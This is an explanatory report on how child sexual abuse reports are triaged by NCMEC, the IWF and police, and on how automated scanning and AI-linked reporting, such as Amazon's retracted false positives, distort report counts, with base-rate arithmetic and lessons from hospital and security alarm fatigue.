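# Triage of child abuse reports when generated content inflates the volume, and what research on alarm fatigue teaches

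## How abuse reports are made, passed on and reviewed

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Companies and members of the public who find it online can report it to a hotline, which passes the reports on. The largest hotline is the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, has run since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year. Investigators can't work through nearly that many, so someone has to triage them, which means deciding which to examine first, which later and which not at all.

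Triage has become harder because software now finds most of the suspect files, faster than any human staff could, and because generative AI lets people produce new abusive images, including altered photographs of real children. Hospitals and computer security teams faced a similar problem decades earlier, with too many alarms and too few people to answer them, and have studied it as alarm fatigue and alert fatigue.

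### From an upload to a police unit

Suppose someone uploads an abusive photograph to a social network. The platform (any online service that hosts or carries users' content) can find out in three main ways.

Hash matching is the oldest of the automated methods. A program computes a short code, the hash, from the uploaded file and compares it with lists of hashes of known CSAM. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so it misses a picture that has been resized. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone compresses or slightly alters the picture, but it occasionally matches two unrelated images. Some perceptual systems let the platform set how close a match must be, and a looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. NCMEC's analysts view a file at least three times before they add its hash to NCMEC's list,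 and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Lists of known images don't include pictures that nobody has reported yet, so platforms look for those with classifiers, models that score how likely a file is to be CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of a Google tool that turns the score into a review priority. The platform still has to choose how high a score must be before it acts.

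The third way is a complaint from another user, which now accounts for a small share of cases. Meta took action against 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before any user reported them, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online*.

An employee may or may not then look at the photograph. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police units and elsewhere. They found that platforms consider their limited staff and the harm to moderators when deciding whether to look. Within 90 minutes of switching on PhotoDNA, one company had so many matches, many of them false, that its moderators would have needed eight months to review them.

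When a platform reports a file without reviewing it, police in the United States may need a warrant to open it. In 2016 a federal appeals court, in the Ackerman case, treated NCMEC as part of the government or its agent, which brings its work under the constitutional limits on searches. A second appeals court held in 2021, in the Wilson case, that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file that no one at the platform had opened. Two other appeals courts accept a hash match to a file that platform staff viewed earlier, so the law differs by region. The CyberTipline form has a checkbox marked "File Viewed by Company". If the platform leaves it empty and the file was not public, NCMEC does not open the file, and many police units apply for a warrant before they do. Grossman and colleagues heard of no court refusing one, but applying for a warrant delays looking at the picture, which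 is the step triage most depends on.

The platform then files its report. US law requires it to report the CSAM it becomes aware of, but not to search for it. Large platforms send reports automatically from their own systems, while smaller ones fill in a web form. Only the type of incident and its date and time are compulsory, and the company decides what else to include. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the interview study, lists what makes a report useful to police: information about the offender, above all the internet (IP) address used for the upload; information about the victim; the file itself (a hash is not enough) or the chat; and the time of the incident. Platforms new to reporting often get this wrong. One at first sent only the addresses from which users had logged in, which are less useful than the upload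 address.

NCMEC first works out which country and agency should receive each report. Software forwards reports to most foreign countries without any initial analysis, and 77% of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States. A domestic report often reaches the police within minutes if the file belongs to a known series. Otherwise it waits for NCMEC's analysts, who take reports with information about a victim earlier and usually finish within a few days. Analysts label the images with details such as the child's estimated age. They also search for earlier reports about the same person, because duplicates are common. Belgium's federal police once received more than 500 reports about a single offender in five months.

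NCMEC then marks the report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on. It marks the report as "informational" if it contains too little, or if the image has circulated widely and been reported many times. NCMEC separately escalates cases that look urgent, and escalated more than 53,000 in 2025.

In the United States, the report now goes to a federal agency or to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional units that also support local police. A detective reads it, judges whether a crime took place and establishes who has jurisdiction. Establishing jurisdiction alone can require several subpoenas. A full investigation adds search warrants, interviews and the forensic examination of devices. One officer said this takes about six months of work for a single tip. A detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, so the task force investigates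 some, sends others to local affiliates and closes the rest.

How often reports lead to an arrest or a rescue is known only roughly. Grossman and colleagues collected estimates that between 5% and 7.6% of task-force reports lead to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's 2022 reports led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being extorted over sexual images. These figures come from congressional testimony and interviews, and nobody knows how many of the closed reports would have led to an abuser. The study's central finding is that an officer can have two reports, each about one person uploading one file, and be unable to tell from them that one will lead nowhere and the other to a child who is currently being abused.

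### Hotlines outside the United States

Reports to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity founded in 1996, typically concern a web address, whereas CyberTipline reports typically concern an account and the person behind it. The IWF's analysts assess the material against UK law and trace the country where the server is located. If the server is in the UK, they have the hosting company remove the material. Otherwise, they can alert the hotline in that country through INHOPE, a network of 50 hotlines of which NCMEC is a founding member. The analysts also search for material on their own initiative.

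This affects which reports are usable in triage. An IWF analyst can get a picture removed without knowing who uploaded it, whereas a CyberTipline report with no information about the uploader may be useless to a detective. The American rule about unopened files also doesn't bind the IWF, which is a British charity. The difference is one of emphasis, since NCMEC also sends removal notices (more than 172,000 in 2025) and the IWF also helps victims directly. With the NSPCC, a children's charity, the IWF runs Report Remove, which lets children in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed. The IWF also offers a hash-matching service to small companies.

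### Base rate, precision and recall

When abuse is rare, automated detection can create a lot of review work because even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If a hypothetical platform received one million uploads, 100 of them abusive, a classifier that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false flags alongside the 90 correct ones.

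| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not abusive | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are true cases, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 90 of about 1,090, or roughly 8%. A tool that errs on only one innocent file in a thousand therefore produces eleven wrong flags for every correct one. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-flag rate *f*, the general formula is

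precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better recall barely raises precision. If the classifier caught all 100 abusive files, precision would rise only to about 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to about 47%. A tenfold rise in the base rate would have about the same effect, which is one reason the same classifier can be useless across a whole platform and quite good on accounts already under suspicion.

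The classic statement of this point is a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000, first version 1999), which begins with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the false positives among them outnumber the sick. People who ignore how rare the disease is and guess something near 99% commit the base-rate fallacy.

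Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that flagged every one of those traces would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson made clear that the numbers were assumptions, but under most reasonable changes to them, the false-alarm rate still limits how useful a detector can be when true cases are rare.

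The 8% in the worked example does not describe the CyberTipline, because perceptual hashes of known material make far fewer errors than this invented classifier, and where platform staff check the flags, they remove many wrong ones before filing. The thousand innocent files become a problem for NCMEC and the police when a platform files reports automatically. One company told Grossman and colleagues that it had automatically reported many files that its AI tool had mistaken for CSAM.

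### Three problems under one name

People who handle reports complain of "false alarms" or "junk" and may mean any of three different things.

A wrong flag is a report of something that is not CSAM. The most common example is a sexual image of an adult, and one officer said there were "a lot" of those. Precision, as defined above, measures only this kind of error.

A flag can be correct but need no action when the material meets the legal definition but gives the police nothing worth pursuing. Some illegal images circulate as jokes, or because people share them in outrage, and each share can produce a report. The form has a "Potential Meme" box for such cases, but platforms often leave it unticked. Closing one of these reports takes an officer several minutes, which adds up to a serious loss of time over hundreds of reports. These reports can be hard to tell apart from ones that need action.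 A report about one uploaded image can look like routine circulation, but one such report led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

A report may correctly flag abuse of a child in real danger but lack the uploader's address or anything else that would lead to a person. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offense had occurred.

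Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Better detection reduces wrong flags but doesn't supply a missing IP address, and a platform whose flags were all correct could still send police more reports than they can handle. A more complete reporting form doesn't reduce the number of reported memes. Published figures often combine these problems. For example, NCMEC's "informational" label covers both widely circulated images and reports with too little information, which Grossman and colleagues call "two important but distinct phenomena".

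### Generated material and automated reports

The term "AI reports" is also ambiguous. It can refer to reports about images, video or text that someone made or altered with generative AI. It can also refer to reports that software files after finding material of any kind, often decades-old photographs. Both kinds add to the volume of reports.

In 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in datasets for training AI models. None of Amazon's reports contained actionable information about an offender or a victim. Of the remaining reports, just over 182,000 involved offenders who possessed generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it.

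With automated reporting, the number of reports rises when companies scan more and falls when scanning stops, whether or not the amount of abuse has changed. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% after EU law first barred platforms from voluntary scanning in December 2020, until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. That exemption expired on April 3, 2026. A new synthetic image is not on any hash list, so a classifier or a person has to catch it the first time, and analysts have to judge it afresh, including whether it shows a real child. Its hash can then be added to a list, and NCMEC now offers companies one for generated CSAM, but a person with an image generator can meanwhile make another image that is not on it.

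### Alarm fatigue

In hospitals, the term refers mainly to bedside monitors, which sound when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or other reading crosses a limit. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) defines alarm fatigue as the desensitization of busy workers who face frequent safety alerts, which can make them respond more slowly or miss an important alarm. The paper describes two kinds of unhelpful alarm. The first is a false alarm, as when a badly attached electrode makes the monitor register an abnormal heartbeat that never happened. The second is accurate but requires no action from the nurse, as when a patient with chronic lung disease always has an oxygen level below the factory-set limit. Hospital staff call this second kind clinically insignificant, and it closely resembles the correctly flagged meme.

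In computer security, a team called a security operations center (SOC) reviews alerts about possible attacks on an organization's computers. Its analysts decide whether each alert deserves investigation, and only a small fraction of alerts point to a real attack. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, describe alert fatigue as the state in which false alerts overwhelm analysts, who then tend to miss actual attacks. They give the example of one week in a company's network, when one of several monitoring tools raised 15,060 alerts.

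The hospital and security definitions overlap but differ. In the hospital definition, a nurse reacts less to an alarm because so many earlier ones meant nothing. The security definition also covers a shortage of time, where an analyst might judge every alert well but cannot reach them all. A detective with 2,000 reports a year is certainly short of time, and may or may not also have begun to react less to each report. More staff would relieve the shortage of time but would do less about lost trust. Axelsson expected that if most alarms were false, a security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to investigate every one.

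## What has filled the queues since 2023

The CyberTipline's annual total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group that relays NCMEC's figures, and then rose slightly to 21.3 million in 2025. Over the same years, reports linked to generative AI rose from a few thousand to 1.5 million, but neither this count nor the annual total measures what it appears to measure.

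### What the totals count

NCMEC attributes the fall in reports in 2024 to changes in how platforms report, and warns that it does not mean less harm. One change was bundling, which lets a platform combine incidents into one report when many users share the same viral picture, instead of filing a report for each. Totals from before and after bundling therefore cannot be compared directly, and we can infer almost nothing about abuse from the difference between them.

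Even unbundled reports can't be counted as separate crimes, because each describes an incident, such as an upload, and the same picture can turn up in new incidents for decades. Images of one child have reached NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Platforms attached 61.8 million files to their 2025 reports, about three per report, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. NCMEC referred 18.8 million reports to police and marked 4.5 million as informational. Together, that is two million more than it received, perhaps because some reports go to more than one country.

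Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the volume, so one company can change the national total by changing how it scans.

Congress can also change the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report online enticement (communicating with a child in order to commit a sexual offense) and child sex trafficking, as they already did with CSAM. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and regards the new number as a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening. Enticement reports rose by 158% in one year, to 1.4 million. NCMEC says the Act contributed to that increase too, but it also sees real growth in sextortion, in which an offender blackmails a child over sexual images.

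### The Amazon reports

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The jump became public in mid-2025, when The New York Times reported 485,000 for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. NCMEC (2025) later put the half-year figure at 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024.

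The number came from a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form, marked "Generative AI". The form's technical documentation tells companies to tick it for files they believe to be AI-generated. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, January 2026) points out that they also tick it for much else. A company may tick it when a user asks for abusive material and gets nothing, when a user uploads a known abusive photograph to a chatbot, or when the company finds an old photograph of abuse in data it is about to train a model on. Unless the company explains why it ticked the box in a free-text field, these reports look the same as reports of newly generated images.

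Amazon had been doing the last of these. A spokesperson said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that about 99.97% came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon compared the data with hashes of known CSAM and deliberately set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything. For a short time, Amazon seemed to have found hundreds of thousands of real abuse images on the public web, which is how Pfefferkorn first read the news.

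That reading was also wrong. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in April that its staff had reviewed the 1,098,047 such reports it filed in 2025 and found 4,376 files that were CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.60%) as false positives.

These figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. Even if that means only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800, a lower false-positive rate than that of the invented classifier in the worked example. But true cases were so rare, at most about two in a million, that precision was 0.4%. Hash matching is normally much more precise. Amazon lost that precision by loosening the threshold and sending the matches on without human review.

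NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so it could not have caught the mistake by looking at the files. It said it had learned of the false positives only that January. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for flooding the system and NCMEC for letting an ambiguous checkbox contribute to six months of headlines and at least one senator's press release. The reports probably distorted the statistics more than they took up analysts' time, since there were no files to open. Amazon says it has since tightened its detection, and it gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed files.

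### The other 400,000

NCMEC has since dropped the Amazon reports from its public count. In March 2026 it still gave the year's figure as 1.5 million, but its overview page *Generative AI (GAI)*, revised later in 2026, gives "more than 400,000". Both versions divide the non-Amazon reports into the same categories, and every number is a minimum.

| AI-linked reports in 2025 | March 2026 | Later version |
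|---|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing generated CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, no text prompt included | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 | 200,000 |
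| Sum of the categories | 330,000 | 397,000 |

In March, the categories added up to about 70,000 fewer than the roughly 400,000 reports left after excluding Amazon's. The later version nearly closes that gap, entirely by enlarging the category NCMEC knows least about. In half of all the AI-linked reports, NCMEC can't tell how AI was involved.

Only about 7,000 reports, fewer than 2%, concern users who generated CSAM or possessed generated CSAM. NCMEC's more prominent figure of 182,000 reports on offenders also includes the attempts and 145,000 reports without a text prompt, which are four-fifths of the total. In those 145,000 reports, the user uploaded an abusive file to an AI tool. The file may well have been a real photograph taken before generative AI existed, and without a prompt, little shows what the user wanted done with it. Such a report isn't evidence of a new generated image, but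 it can still matter a great deal to the police because the user had CSAM to upload.

Reports from companies other than Amazon, which make up the 400,000, may also have risen during the year. If Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half, everyone else sent about 105,000, of which OpenAI filed 75,000. For the full year to exceed 400,000 without Amazon, the other companies must have filed around 300,000 in the second half, nearly three times as many. That is hard to reconcile with CyberTipline head Fallon McNulty's remark that AI-linked reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's categories cover the whole year, so they don't show which kind of report grew.

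NCMEC's file labels are a more direct measure because its staff apply them after looking at the material. Staff categorized 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025, many more than the companies had. In 2025 alone they labeled 14.6 million files of all kinds, so the AI-generated files would have made up about 1% of that year's total even if all of them had arrived that year.

### Counts from other hotlines

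The British IWF finds a similar proportion, though it counts differently. It counts reports, each of which may contain web addresses, images, videos or directions for finding abusive material. According to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, its analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610. Only 491 of the confirmed reports contained realistic generated material, but these held 8,029 criminal images and videos, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

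The growth rate at the IWF hotline over the same year depends heavily on whether one counts reports, files, videos or still images. Reports with generated material rose by 154%, from 193 in 2024. Generated files rose by only about 15%, because the IWF had already found some 7,000 the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which is the source of the IWF's widely repeated figure of a 260-fold increase. Still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. The IWF says that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public sends in, and that the release of open-source video models in 2025 may have shifted offenders from pictures to videos.

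Still images have since risen again. The IWF found 6,310 generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The IWF's own annual figures give 4,586 for 2025, which doesn't affect the comparison. The half-year count leaves out videos, according to *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026). The same article reports that Report Remove received 420 requests in those six months from children who believed someone had faked or altered a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures count requests rather than files, and they don't depend on where analysts search.

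INHOPE, which had 57 member hotlines by the end of 2025, publishes much larger numbers but counts a smaller unit, a record, which is the web address of a single image or video. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives 4,781,125 suspected records and 3,235,179 that hotlines confirmed as illegal. INHOPE says suspected records rose by more than 450% from 1,055,210 in 2024, but the 2025 figure is about four and a half times the earlier one, an increase of roughly 350%. The 2024 figure is also in doubt. A year earlier, INHOPE had announced almost 2.5 million records for 2024, as the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse imagery being shared online by use of artificial intelligence* reported, and from that base the number less than doubled.

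Some of the rise came from a change in how offenders post. Better Internet for Kids, an EU program that collects data from European hotlines, says offenders increasingly upload single frames from a video instead of one composite picture, so one video can become dozens of web addresses. Bulgaria's hotline alone processed 72% of INHOPE's records, so the network's total largely reflects that hotline's activity. INHOPE reports that AI-generated content is also increasing but gives no figure for it.

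The most dramatic recent figure, an increase of more than 8,400% in AI-linked reports, comes from the *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), published in November by Childlight, a child-safety research institute. Childlight calculated it from NCMEC's existing counts, comparing 400,000 reports for 2025 with 4,700 for 2023, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The figure therefore measures growth in American reports, not in images or victims. Childlight warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. It wants hotlines to distinguish fully synthetic images from altered pictures of identifiable children, which the American checkbox doesn't do.

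### Whether more reports mean more abuse

NCMEC and its critics interpret the long rise in reports before 2024 differently. When NCMEC published its half-year figures in 2025, an NCMEC official said that they "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". In *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, Grimm (2024) disputed the common description of the rise as an "explosion". Using published figures from NCMEC and 15 technology companies, Grimm found that reports grew little until 2013 and then rose linearly by about 3.93 million a year. An exponential curve fitted the decade worse, with a mean squared error 15 times as large. The pandemic made no detectable difference. Because social media companies file nearly all the reports and the number of social media accounts had also grown steadily, Grimm concluded that growth in users was the main reason for the rise.

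The straight line is convincing, but it doesn't show that account growth drove the increase in reports, because any two quantities that rise steadily for ten years will correlate. Grimm's own data also show that reports per 1,000 accounts rose from about one to almost eight over the decade. At eight per 1,000, the 36.2 million reports of 2023 imply about 4.5 billion accounts, which would have produced about 4.5 million reports at the old rate. More than 30 million of that year's reports therefore depend on the higher rate, which growth in accounts can't explain. Grimm acknowledges the rise in the rate, but the paper's summary still says that account growth "largely" drove the increase.

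The rate could have risen because companies scanned more, because users shared the same pictures more, or because more people abused children or sought out the images. The totals aren't enough to separate these causes. A review by Meta of 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC points toward careless sharing. Meta judged that more than 75% of the accounts showed no malicious intent. Some of those users were expressing disgust, and some were teenagers sharing pictures with each other. The sample is tiny and the judgment was Meta's own, but Meta filed more than 84% of all reports in every year from 2019 to 2023, so its practices matter more than any other company's. Police have also complained about the quality of its reports.

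The years since 2023 do not fit Grimm's line at all. It would have predicted about 40 million reports in 2024 and 44 million in 2025, roughly twice what arrived, and social media did not lose enough users to explain the gap. Grimm could fairly reply that the test is meaningless because bundling changed what counts as one report. But that would mean a change in the reporting form can outweigh five years of growth in users. The drop in European reports when scanning stopped in 2020 also suggested that report counts depend on more than the number of users.

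NCMEC's position has a similar weakness. It attributed the 2024 fall in reports to reporting practices but treated the 2025 rise in AI-linked reports as a rise in harm, although one company's reporting practices had caused most of it. It has been more careful about trafficking, where it attributes the change to the new law. It has also been more careful about sadistic online exploitation, where it described the more than doubling of reports as "largely driven by enhanced industry reporting".

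Reports made by people are better evidence of rising abuse than those generated by automated scanning. Victims filed more than 5,700 reports in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Reports of financial sextortion rose by 37%, to 137 a day. These figures are consistent with a real increase in some kinds of abuse, though victims may have become more willing to report. These reports make up a very small part of the total volume.

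### The share that generated content explains

The total number of reports to the CyberTipline fell between 2023 and 2025, so there was no overall increase to attribute to generated content. The total rose by about 850,000 from 2024 to 2025, but reports from Amazon AI Services rose by more than that, from 30,759 to 1,098,047. Without the reports Amazon retracted, the 2025 total would be about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 total.

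Several categories grew while others shrank, leaving the total flat. Excluding Amazon's reports, enticement reports grew by about 860,000, trafficking reports by about 80,000 and AI-linked reports by about 350,000. If all 350,000 involved generated content, it would account for roughly 27% of the combined growth in these categories. That is a generous upper limit, because the 350,000 include the 200,000 reports in which the AI's role is unknown, as well as reports of old photographs that users uploaded to AI tools. The 7,000 or so reports about users who made or possessed generated content account for only about 0.5%.

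At the IWF, confirmed reports rose by 7% in 2025, or about 20,000, and reports with generated material rose by 298, which is about 1.5% of the increase. As a share of everything a hotline received or confirmed, generated content looks like this:

| Source and period | Unit | Generated or AI-linked | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC 2025, without Amazon's AI reports | Reports, any link to AI | 400,000 | 20.3 million | 2% |
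| NCMEC 2025, users generating or possessing | Reports | 7,000 | 21.3 million | 0.03% |
| IWF 2025 | Confirmed reports | 491 | 311,610 | 0.2% |
| IWF 2025 | Criminal images | 4,586 | 449,298 | 1% |
| IWF 2025 | Criminal videos | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5% |
| INHOPE hotlines in 26 countries, early 2026 | Reports received | 8,077 | 345,812 | 2% |

The last row, from Better Internet for Kids, covers January to March 2026. Reports of computer-generated material rose 151% from the previous quarter to 8,077, although in some countries that category also includes drawings and animations.

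## The case for reporting every suspicion and reviewing every report

Hotlines would still receive nearly as many reports as they do now without generated content. One response is to accept the volume, with platforms reporting everything that might be CSAM and people reviewing all of it. Few people defend that position in full, but Congress has written much of it into law, and many people who handle reports agree with part of it.

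### Unequal costs

The argument for reporting every suspicion is that reporting a harmless picture wastes some of an officer's time, while failing to report one that would have led to an abuser may let the abuse go on for years. The platform's staff can't reliably tell these pictures apart, because the evidence they would need is usually in the uploader's home or on the uploader's devices, where only the police can look. The law also favors reporting, since a platform can be fined for knowingly failing to report but not for reporting too much.

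We can write the cost argument as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a report leads to a child in danger, *H* the harm that acting on it would prevent, and *c* the cost of handling it. The platform should report whenever

*pH* > *c*.

If preventing harm to a child is worth 10,000 hours of an officer's time and handling a report takes one hour, the platform should report any file with more than one chance in 10,000 of leading police to a child in danger. Valuing the officer's time differently would move this threshold, but it would stay very low, and almost any suspicious file would exceed it.

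The rule counts the hour that a report takes, but not what happens to the other reports during that hour. If the officer has nothing else to do, that doesn't matter. If *N* reports are waiting, all of them wait longer. Let *q* be the chance that a waiting report leads to a child in danger, *t* the hours the new report takes, and *h* the harm done by each hour's delay to a real case. The rule becomes

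*pH* > *c* + *Nqth*.

If 2,000 reports are waiting, each has a 5% chance of being real, and delaying a real case by an hour is as bad as losing an hour of an officer's time, the added term is 100 hours. This raises the threshold from one chance in 10,000 to about one in 100.

The loss is larger when a police unit can never catch up, because each report it examines then leaves another unexamined for good. For example, a unit that can examine 1,000 reports a year might receive exactly that many, 50 of which lead to a child in danger, and find all 50. Platforms then send another 1,000 reports, five of which lead to a child in danger. Each new report has a one in 200 chance of doing so, which easily passes the original rule. But if the officers can't tell the new reports from the old ones, they examine half of the 2,000 and find only about 27 of the 55 cases, about 23 fewer than before the extra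 reports arrived.

This result holds only if the officers cannot tell weaker reports from stronger ones. If they could, they would set the weaker ones aside and lose only the time spent sorting.

### What officers can tell from a report

The best evidence on this comes from the Stanford interviews of 2023 and early 2024. Their central finding was that officers often can't tell a promising report from an empty one. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that many big cases come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. A former officer recalled that when there were few enough reports, police routinely investigated single uploads and sometimes found sophisticated offenders who had "slipped up and got one CyberTip". Police no longer investigate many of those reports because they receive too many.

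That memory supports both sides. It shows that reports which look trivial are worth investigating, but also that police stopped investigating them when the volume rose. The main reason for reporting everything is that the sender is uncertain. But extra reports do the most damage when the officer who receives them is just as uncertain, which is often the case.

*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imagined detective's morning with eight new reports. Two concern single images that are decades old, uploaded under names that are probably fake. Most such reports lead nowhere, but a few lead to an abuser, and the detective can't tell which ones will. A third shows a horrific new video, but after 30 minutes the detective realizes that the uploader's case has already gone to another unit. Three more contain the same well-known meme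 and take 15 minutes to close. The seventh needs a search warrant and turns out to contain the same meme. The last is a sextortion case in which the offender is almost certainly in West Africa, though local police can still help the child.

Officers choose among such reports partly by instinct, and one described triage as more of an art than a science. Many give priority to names they recognize, such as registered sex offenders, or to people in positions of trust, such as teachers. One interviewee objected that someone unknown to the police might be the greater risk.

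The study has limits as evidence about officers. Only eight of the 66 interviewees worked or had worked in American law enforcement, not counting some who had since moved to other jobs, and only about a quarter of the people the researchers approached agreed to talk. The interviews also recorded what officers believe about their own judgment but didn't test it, for example by having them rank old reports whose outcomes were known. The reports may contain useful signals that officers miss.

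The arrest figures don't show how many reports are worth investigating either. The 5% estimate comes from testimony to Congress in 2023, and the 7.6% from one officer's account of that year's reports. Both cover only reports sent to the regional task forces. A low arrest rate could mean that most reports contain nothing to find, or that police lack time to investigate them. Some interviewees believed full investigation would uncover hands-on abuse in more than 5% of reports, but Grossman and colleagues say the true share is unknown.

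Whether police could review every report depends on whether "review" means a first look or a full investigation. The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023. If a first look took 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 227,000 hours, the work of roughly 130 full-time officers. That is about two per task force, which seems affordable. Full investigations would take far more staff. NCMEC considered 670,491 of the reports actionable. A former officer recalled having about 15 active cases at a time, and another officer said a full investigation took six months. At that pace, one detective would finish 30 cases a year, and the actionable reports would need more than 22,000 detectives. Federal funding for the task forces was $40.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about $45 per report, though states and local police also pay for this work.

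Reviewers can realistically take only a brief look at every report, which is often not enough to show which ones deserve a thorough investigation.

### The duty to report

Once a platform has "actual knowledge" of an "apparent violation" of the laws against CSAM, it must report it as soon as reasonably possible, and NCMEC must make every report available to law enforcement. Neither may drop a report because it looks unpromising. One former platform employee said that colleagues "roll their eyes" at having to report a 30-year-old viral meme, but that arguing against any reporting duty is politically very hard.

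The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the reporting duty to trafficking and enticement and raised the fines for platforms that knowingly and willfully fail to report. The maximum fine rose from $150,000 to $600,000 for a first violation and from $300,000 to $850,000 for a later one. For platforms with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximums rose to $850,000 and $1 million.

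It also required platforms to keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, as the Stanford researchers had recommended. The old limit made delays especially harmful. A former officer described putting a CyberTipline report aside for more urgent cases and returning to it after the platform had deleted the account data. Keeping the material for a year makes such losses less likely, but it doesn't protect a child whose abuse continues while the report waits.

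NCMEC had been unable to put CyberTipline files on commercial cloud services, partly because the companies running them could be liable for holding illegal images. This limited its use of machine learning and its ability to compare files at scale. According to AOC Safe Environment's *The CyberTipline*, the Act also addressed that liability, and this was one of several Stanford recommendations acted on within a hundred days. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, also described several key improvements in those months. Most of them make reports easier to process without reducing the number that platforms have to send.

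Platforms also report more than the law clearly demands. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. A platform that doesn't report the picture may have broken the law if the person turns out to be 17, so it reports it. "No one blesses you and says you've done what you need to do," one employee told them. Another, whose company was new to reporting, said over-reporting seemed best, then asked the researchers whether that was right.

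The legal danger in such cases is probably smaller than platforms fear. The fines apply only to knowing and willful failures, and an honest mistake about someone's age is hard to describe that way. But a platform can't be sure how a jury would see it, and a missed case could bring terrible publicity. Over-reporting carries no fine, so even a small risk is enough for a cautious lawyer to recommend it.

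### Files that nobody has opened

Platforms can automatically report every match within moments, but American police may need a warrant to open files that no one at the platform has viewed, and getting one slows the review.

The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but generally not searches by private companies. If a company opens a customer's file on its own initiative, police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. So an officer can look at a picture that a moderator has already seen, but it is less clear whether an officer can open a file that only a program has examined.

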